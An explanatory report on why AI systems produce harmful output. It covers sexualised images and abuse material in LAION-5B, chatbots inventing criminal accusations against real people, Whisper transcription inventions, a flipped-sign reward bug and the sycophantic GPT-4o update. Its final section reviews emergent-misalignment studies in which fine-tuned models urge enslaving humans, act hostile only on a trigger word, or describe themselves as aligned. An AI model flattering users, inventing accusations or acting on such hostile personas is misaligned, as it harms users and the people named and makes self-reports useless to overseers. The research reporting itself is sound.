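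### Sexualised images and LAION-5B

Neutral prompts can also produce sexual content, far more often for girls and women than for boys and men. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) used prompts that gave only an age, from 12 to 18, and a sex. A classifier labelled the output as sexualised or not. For girls, the rate of sexualised output peaked at 73% for VQGAN-CLIP, an early image generator, and 42% for Stable Diffusion. For boys, it never exceeded 9% in either model.

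For ethical reasons, the researchers did not look at the output for ages under 18. To check the classifier, two of them independently labelled 200 VQGAN-CLIP pictures for the age of 18. They judged 75% and 88% of the female pictures to be sexualised, while the classifier flagged 47%. For the male pictures, the two researchers' figures were 9% and 12%, and the classifier's was 3%. The classifier was therefore more likely to undercount than overcount. These rates are for models from 2022 and cannot be applied to current products, which usually have more filters.

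The association was also present in CLIP, which both generators used to interpret prompts. Wolfe and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP with ordinary photographs of professionals. In eight of them, photographs of businesswomen were closer to sexual descriptions, relative to descriptions of the profession, than photographs of businessmen were. All but one of the nine versions were trained on OpenAI's private dataset. The other, trained on LAION-400M, had the bias for scientists and doctors as well, so the pattern isn't specific to one dataset.

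A year after the first version of that study, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that LAION-5B included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION-5B is a public collection of more than five billion links to web pictures, and Stable Diffusion was trained on part of it. The full report is Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, where CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such material "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

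LAION, the organisation behind the collection, withdrew its datasets. 404 Media reported, based on public chats on LAION's Discord server, that its leaders had known such material might be in them. Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory also called on anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them. The Observatory also wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

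The audit confirmed that the collection contained hundreds of abuse images, which is a grave matter whatever their effect on a model, but it did not show that they caused the sexualised output that Wolfe and colleagues measured. They made up fewer than one in five million of the collection's five billion images, although the count covers only images that were already known. Legal pornography is a more likely source, because the web contains far more of it and its captions often call adult women "girls". Women from some parts of the world are also sexualised more than others. When University of Washington researchers asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a person, it sexualised certain women of colour.

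### Testing whether the data is the cause

The best evidence that data causes harmful output comes from an experiment in the 2020 study. Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining one copy of GPT-2 on web documents with low toxicity and another on web documents with high toxicity. Because both copies started from the same model, the difference in their results can be attributed to the documents.

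| Version of GPT-2 | At least one toxic continuation in 25, non-toxic prompts | The same, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 9% |
| Original | 48% | 33% |
| Further training on toxic text | 77% | 93% |

One limit of the experiment is that Perspective both sorted the documents and scored the output, so any quirk of the classifier affects both. Another is that the researchers added training to a finished model instead of repeating its pretraining, which may explain why 23% of the non-toxic prompts still led to toxic text. Still, the differences are large and run in the expected direction. The prompt matters too. When CTRL wrote like Wikipedia and had no prompt, it was clearly less toxic than the other models, but when it was given the first halves of web sentences, it was almost as toxic as they were.

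For images, much of the evidence shows only that biases in the output resemble biases in the training data. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same harmful stereotypes in CLIP and in a large dataset used to train CLIP models. This would be expected if the data caused the bias, but the model and the dataset could also both reflect stereotypes that are common everywhere.

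To make the comparison more precise, Girrbach and colleagues measured how often thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", occurred with pictures of women in LAION-400M. They then generated 742,000 pictures with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, and plotted the share of women in the generated pictures for each word against the share in the data. A straight line through the points accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. For CLIP, the figure ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on the test pictures.

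The 64% figure describes how well the data predicts which words lean male and which lean female, not how much of the bias the data causes. If a model drew 20 percentage points more men for every word, the line would fit just as well and the figure would not change. The researchers also had to assume that LAION-400M was similar to the parts of LAION-5B that the two versions of Stable Diffusion had learned from. Even so, a match across so many words is much harder to explain by coincidence than a match on a few stereotypes.

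Part of the bias could come from other sources, such as CLIP, the model that early versions of Stable Diffusion use to convert the prompt into numbers. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so, as Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge, bias may enter through CLIP even if LAION's pictures are balanced. LAION also used CLIP to help select the pictures in LAION-5B, keeping only those that CLIP scored as matching their captions.

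Filtering can also change the balance of the training data. Suppose a collection has 500 pictures of men, 20 of them sexual, and 500 pictures of women, 100 of them sexual. If the developer removes all the sexual pictures, 480 pictures of men and 400 of women remain, and the share of men rises from 50% to about 55%. The filter reduces the harm from sexual images but adds to the harm from underrepresenting women.

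Another possible cause is the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. High values usually give pictures that match the prompt better but vary less, so a model that would otherwise show mostly men could show almost only men. Gupta and Brown kept this setting the same for all their Stable Diffusion models, so their study cannot show how much it contributes.

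A direct test would require training two image generators from scratch in the same way, one on the original pictures and one on a rebalanced set. Girrbach and colleagues suggest using rebalanced data in future work, particularly on race, because LAION-400M had too few pictures of non-white people with the relevant words in their captions to give a clear result.

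## Why do models invent damaging claims?

A language model can accuse a real person of a crime that no document in its training data connects with them, even when a user only asks who that person is. Such an accusation is a hallucination. Hallucinations caused 56 of the 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied.

### Martin Bernklau and Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In 2024, the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see what it would say about his articles. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric institution, according to Simon Thorne's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (Nieman Lab, 2024). heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that the chatbot also called him a swindler of widows, claimed that he had confessed in court, and gave his full address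 and telephone number. The real offenders were defendants in trials that Bernklau had covered.

According to Thorne, Copilot made the false claims because the words most strongly associated with Bernklau's name in the training text came from those trials. A reporter's byline and a defendant's name can both appear close to the word "abuse", and a model that relies on such associations may confuse the two roles. But Thorne had to presume that the articles were in the training data. Copilot also cited web sources for its answer, so it may have confused the roles while combining search results. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that these sources included videos about the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the German national anthem, and that only one linked video came from Bernklau.

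When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened. But the answer gave his correct home town and number of children, and the age gap between two of the sons was close to the real one, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. Such details make a false story more believable to people who know the family. The Decoder reported that it was unclear where ChatGPT had obtained the correct details or why it had invented the murders.

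### Generating and classifying statements

The best-known general explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. To explain such errors, they compare generating a valid statement with classifying a given statement as valid or false. In the classification task, half the examples are valid statements from the training data and half are false ones picked at random.

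Any language model can serve as a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the researchers count a date as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. Suppose half of the wrong dates pass this threshold. Those 182 dates have a combined probability above 182/364, so the model will output a wrong date more than half the time.

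A related argument covers correct dates that fall below the threshold. The general result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the largest number of valid answers to any question and E is the smallest number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the answers above the threshold and the frequency of those same answers in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

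For a birthday question, there are 2 valid answers (V), the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones (E), so V/E is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the examples and δ is 1%, it will give false answers at least 18% of the time.

Models can invent claims even if every statement in their training data is true. A model can learn to tell correct spellings from wrong ones because spelling follows patterns, but no such pattern lets it work out a person's birthday from their name. A model may also repeat errors in its training data.

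### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the researchers derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once. Suppose a collection has ten statements about birthdays: six about Albert Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two local councillors. Two of the ten are singletons, so the rate is 20%.

The bound uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample. If users' questions resemble the training data, about 20% of them will concern people whose birthdays were not in it. The model cannot work out these dates, so its answers will nearly always be wrong. The model could have memorised the councillors' own birthdays, but the number of councillors indicates how many other people's birthdays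 are missing from the data.

With s for the singleton rate and N for the number of training statements, the full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. The table works it out for a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration (δ = 0).

| Training statements (N) | 2/E | Allowance for sampling | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
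| 10,000 | 0.5% | 90.3% | No bound |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

The usual summary, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations, is therefore a close approximation for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% with 100 million statements.

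The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and always written in the same way. It also assumes that all the training statements are valid and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in training. The researchers expect even more errors if the data contains mistakes, if a fact can be stated in several ways, or if users' questions differ from the training data. Poor calibration can reduce errors. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large.

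Criminal records fit these assumptions less well than birthdays do. Most people have no murder conviction, so a model that never mentioned one would nearly always be right. The theorem helps to explain why ChatGPT might say something false about Holmen, a little-known man in Trondheim, but not why it accused him of murder. One possible reason is that web pages naming a private person together with a home town and young children are often news reports about a crime or an accident. Nobody has tested this explanation in Holmen's case.

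### The incentive to guess

Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit when it has no answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point and never loses one. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each answer on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with some invented details.

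Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected score, usual marking | Expected score, 90% threshold | Score for "I don't know" |
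|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (random birthday) | 0.003 | −8.97 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the usual marking, guessing is always the better choice, but under the new marking it is better only when the model is more than 90% confident. A model would still lose the same nine points for inventing a murder as for getting a birthday wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users.

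### Disputes about the explanation

Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not measure how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out this gap and describes an experiment to fill it, which compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response is different. The survey of ten tests shows that the incentive to guess exists, but without such evidence it is unclear how many of a chatbot's false claims that incentive causes.

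Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which bad incentives increase. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no fine-tuning. They give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most of what people ask a chatbot to do. Both sides accept that a model which must always answer will sometimes be wrong.

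A third dispute concerns the meaning of "fact". The singleton bound first appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) observes that a fact in that paper's framework is any statement that can occur in the source documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, and a libel that Wikipedia did contain would count as a fact. The 2025 paper avoids this by assuming that all its training data is valid. But real web data includes false accusations, and the theorem does not cover a model that repeats one.

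### Invented text in speech transcripts

Models that transcribe speech can also invent damaging statements, and an investigator can check their output against the recording. In the main early study, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that they used more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

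About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful because they described violence, made up associations between people or things, or implied a false authority. This suggests that roughly one transcript in 260 contained a harmful invention. At that rate, a hospital or court that transcribes thousands of recordings would probably get several.

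*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in transcripts of recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity. Whisper writes one token at a time, using both the sound and the text it has already written. During a pause, the sound provides little information, so the earlier text has more influence on the next token. Invented text is therefore more likely in transcripts of people whose speech contains long pauses, including many people with aphasia.

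Later studies tested this more directly with recordings that contain no speech. The correct transcript is empty, so any text is invented. The usual measure of accuracy, the word error rate, compares a transcript with a reference that contains words, so it misses this failure. The main tests are in Barański and colleagues' *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Aparin, Popov and colleagues' *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), and *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech that also tested several newer systems on noise.

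| System | Study | Recordings without speech for which it wrote text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Barański and colleagues | 40.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Aparin and colleagues | 86.9% |
| Whisper small | Aparin and colleagues | 72.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 35.5% |
| Funasr-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |

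The two figures for Whisper large-v3 show how much the result depends on the choice of recordings. Barański and colleagues found that the rate also varies with the length of the recordings. None of these percentages is comparable with the 1% in *Careless Whisper*, which came from recordings of people talking. They also do not measure harm, since much of the text that Barański and colleagues collected consisted of repeated acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases, applause markers and animal noises.

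The newer systems still wrote text for at least a quarter of the noise recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* reports a rate of 4.5% for its own system, on its own test set. Some faults may pass from one system to another, because developers trained models such as Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on transcripts produced by Whisper. However, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper invents less than the original Whisper on long recordings.

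### Fault in the courts

In the United States, someone suing for defamation normally has to show that the publisher was at fault. A private individual must prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. These rules are hard to apply to a hallucination, because the user did not want the falsehood and nobody at the company wrote it or read it beforehand.

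*Walters v. OpenAI* was apparently the first suit over a chatbot's defamatory output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint. ChatGPT wrote that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the case, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

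According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the claim. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company was not negligent, because it works to reduce hallucinations and warns users about them, according to Big Law Reporter's *OpenAI wins landmark defamation case over ChatGPT's alleged false output*.

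If other courts follow this reasoning, general warnings and reasonable precautions may protect a developer even when its model invents a serious accusation. The person accused may never have seen the warnings. But the facts favoured OpenAI, and a plaintiff would have a stronger case if a reader had believed the claim and acted on it.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products falsely said he had been accused of raping a minor and convicted of assault, among many other claims. Google does not argue that the statements are true.

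At this stage of the case, Delaware courts ask only whether the alleged facts are conceivable, so the ruling does not establish that Google was at fault. Adams distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had decided it after both sides had gathered evidence, and because Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. She has not yet decided the effect of Google's disclaimers.

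Part of Starbuck's evidence is the AI's own alleged statement that it had given false claims about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could not call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its output. Adams held that the figure was at least possible. It would be weak evidence at trial unless Google's records confirmed it, since chatbots can invent statistics as well as criminal convictions. She also left open whether Starbuck had manipulated the AI into the admission, so the wording of his prompts may become important. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory of actual malice, which also involves the chatbot's alleged disclosures about Google.

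Another suit, *Murray v. Alphabet*, concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. A Utah man alleges that an overview invented sex-crime accusations against him that appeared nowhere else. He says strangers confronted him and he lost clients and contracts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026). If the accusations did appear nowhere else, Google cannot say that it merely repeated someone else's mistake. The case moved to federal court in May 2026.

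In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich has held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they combine material from other websites into new claims, as Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* reports. Google argued that users could check the linked sources, but the court answered that the summaries would be pointless if users had to do so, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*. The reported reasoning depends on whose statements the overviews were, and includes little about what Google knew or intended. The order is a temporary injunction, which Google was contesting in June 2026, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

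Bernklau had less success with his criminal complaint, which the authorities rejected because no real person counted as the author of the claims, according to heise online. After a data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, then returned a few days later. Microsoft had already been told about them, so repeating them would be harder to excuse as an unforeseen error. Microsoft later gave Copilot a scripted reply stating that Bernklau was innocent.

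Holmen relied on data protection law instead. In 2025, with the help of the European privacy group noyb, he complained to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority that OpenAI had broken the accuracy principle of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* sets out this argument, which concerns whether the personal data is accurate and so does not require proof that OpenAI meant to accuse him. noyb also rejects the defence that succeeded in Georgia, arguing that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. Correction is difficult in practice, however. OpenAI has said that it can block output about a person who complains, but only by blocking everything about that person, including what is true.

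## How can further training make a model harmful?

After pretraining, a model can produce hostile text, repeat stereotypes and have gaps in its knowledge. Developers fine-tune it to make it a polite assistant. This mostly works, but it can also introduce harmful behaviour that the model rarely showed before, sometimes on subjects that the new training didn't cover.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

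In supervised fine-tuning, the training software takes a prompt with a desired answer and computes a loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(token),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the desired answer, and p(token) is the probability that the model gives to each one after the prompt and the tokens before it. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is about 3.0. If training raises them to 0.8 and 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.7. To get there, the software works out how the loss would change if each weight (one of the model's internal numbers) changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

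The formula has no term for other prompts, but the model uses the same weights to answer all of them. A training step that changes how a model writes code may therefore also change its advice about marriage. Developers depend on this to carry good manners learned from thousands of conversations into millions of others, but bad behaviour can spread in the same way.

Reinforcement learning needs no desired answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program or a second model gives each a score, called a reward. In the simplest version, the software then changes the weights in proportion to

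(reward − average reward) × slope of ln p(answer).

If three answers score 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5. The software makes the third answer more likely, with a strength of 4, and the first two less likely, with strengths of 3 and 1. It does this whatever the score measures, so if the score rewards the wrong thing, training makes the model do more of it.

### The flipped sign of 2019

The clearest example of such a mistake comes from early work on human preferences at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue ordinary passages of text in a style that people liked. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model that had learned from people's comparisons of continuations. The full reward was

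R = r − β × ln(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability of the text under the model in training, and ρ is its probability under the original GPT-2. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from normal language, and β sets its weight. Without it, a model can discover strings of nonsense that happen to get a high score.

During one run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Most likely, the whole expression changed sign and the penalty then changed sign again, so the penalty still worked as intended. The invented scores in the table show why this matters.

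| Continuation | r | Penalty | Correct: r − penalty | Everything reversed: −r + penalty | Only r reversed: −r − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 6 | −8 | 8 | −4 |

Reversing the whole reward makes gibberish score highest, but if only r, the part based on human preferences, is reversed, the best strategy is to write fluent text that people dislike as much as possible. The people who compared the texts had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so GPT-2 soon produced little else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only when the run had finished.

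The passages that GPT-2 continued contained no request for sexual content, so this was a clear case of unsolicited harmful output. Safety training carries this risk because a reward model has to learn what people find most objectionable in order to penalize it, and a single wrong sign makes training reward that content instead.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward can also be wrong more subtly, by giving too much weight to something that is usually good. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Suppose a man asks for help wording an angry email to his employer. If the reply also praises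 his courage and urges him to resign tonight, that part is harmful advice he did not ask for.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real fault, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

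An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, while the ratings from users' feedback buttons are 0.4 and 0.9. If the button ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

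The tests before the release did not stop it. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it put the positive results first. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check in any case, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether people liked the answers. (Sycophancy can also build up over weeks of chat, which is a separate problem.)

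OpenAI's account of its own model is what the company believes, not the result of an experiment that removed one reward at a time. Still, the timing fits, and the explanation requires no unusual assumptions.

### Emergent misalignment

In both cases, the training directly rewarded the harmful behaviour. Researchers have since found that a model can become harmful on subjects its new training did not cover, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

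In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program and did not mention security. The answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. In one example, the code copied a file and then gave everybody permission to alter the copy. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

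The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming. They sampled many answers to each at a temperature of 1, used an ordinary copy of GPT-4o to score the answers from 0 to 100, and discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the remaining answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, a suggestion that a bored user try expired medicines, and a suggestion that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a killer.

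Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. A copy trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the problem. Another copy was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for that code, for instance to teach a class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned either. Since the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention implied by the examples is the important factor. A programmer can be helpful by supplying flawed code for a class, but not by slipping the same flaw into a customer's software.

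The last comparison was with a copy trained to comply with harmful requests. It complied, but did not show the insecure-code model's hostility in answer to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model still refused most explicit requests for harm, so a test that checks only for such refusals would miss most of the problem.

Training can make a model harmful even when the data contains nothing recognisably harmful. Researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and then removed the instruction from the records. The data featured numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A fresh copy of GPT-4o trained on these sequences gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the sequences. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

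In another experiment, the model was misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. A user who included the trigger by chance could get a hostile reply to a harmless question, and a tester who never included it would find nothing wrong.

### How large the effect is

The 20% figure needs some care because Betley's team chose the eight questions for the interesting answers they produced. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of the answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. The average scores for five of the questions also differ widely, on a scale where 100 is fully aligned.

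| Subject of the question | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code |
|---|---|---|
| The model's wish | 65.9 | 98.0 |
| What it would do as ruler of the world | 66.8 | 96.7 |
| How to make a quick buck | 83.7 | 92.5 |
| Feeling bored | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Having had enough of a husband | 91.4 | 93.5 |

The two copies of the model differ most on questions that invite it to talk about its own desires or about power. They are close on everyday questions, although an average of 95 can still include a few terrible answers. Most people ask chatbots about everyday matters, so the headline rate probably overstates how often they would get a harmful answer.

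The effect also depends on the model. In Betley's experiments, it was almost absent in weaker models but appeared in about 50% of GPT-4.1's answers. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models that anyone can download, usually training one copy of each on secure code and another on insecure code. They had each model complete 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a friend's betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code said it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the friend down with a gun.

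Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly worse after training on insecure code in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the size of the effect was 0.67, but this depends heavily on a few very large models. Some of the sentences are also less neutral than the researchers intended. One begins with what the speaker is willing to do to avoid being shut down, which hints at something drastic.

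Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on bad code. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly worse on the sentences. Part of this is not very surprising, because several of the sentences concern human safety, which is close to what the models were trained on.

### Explanations

Betley's team and others have proposed that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona in the model. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writers, including criminals and internet trolls. Someone who secretly plants flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. Training on such code might therefore make the model write more like a malicious character in general. This would also explain why training on flawed code requested for a class does not have the same effect.

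Betley and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. Training on insecure code strengthened a feature linked to toxic characters, and the feature then became active on prompts unrelated to code. Other researchers have increased or reduced misalignment by adding a similar pattern to the model's activity or subtracting it, so the pattern is probably a cause of the harmful answers and not just a sign of them.

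But some of these models behave inconsistently, which a single malicious character should not do. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned one at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time, although they also produced harmful answers.

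The insecure-code copy usually failed to identify its own very harmful answers. Given a choice between its real answer and a substitute, it picked the real one 97% of the time when that answer was harmless but 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen the traits behind harmful answers without much effect on the traits behind self-description. This explanation is compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which the model has several personas or only parts of one. It also means that asking a model whether it is safe is a poor way to find out.

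Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer an explanation that does without a persona. They argue that bad behaviour spreads furthest to the questions that most resemble the training data, as judged by the model before its fine-tuning. Inside a language model, similar prompts tend to produce similar lists of numbers, as similar pictures do in CLIP. The researchers averaged the lists for all the training prompts and measured each test question's distance from that average:

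distance = 1 − cosine similarity,

where the cosine similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. They used 822 prompts that people had typed to real chatbots, chosen because a malicious answer to each was possible. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73. Nearby questions got worse answers. Before the fine-tuning, the correlation was almost zero.

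This is a strong result, but −0.73 makes the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which hides much of the variation between single prompts, and they report the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. For three of the four kinds of training data, open-ended questions also tended to be nearer, and such questions may leave more room for a harmful answer. For insecure code, however, openness does not explain the pattern.

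An experiment that changed only the format of the training data gives more direct support. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as small computer programs that returned the same advice, and insecure code as conversations about programming. Misaligned answers were on average about half as common when the data was in code format. If the content alone created a malicious persona, the format should matter much less. Betley's team had similarly found that their insecure-code models were more harmful when asked to answer in the form of code.

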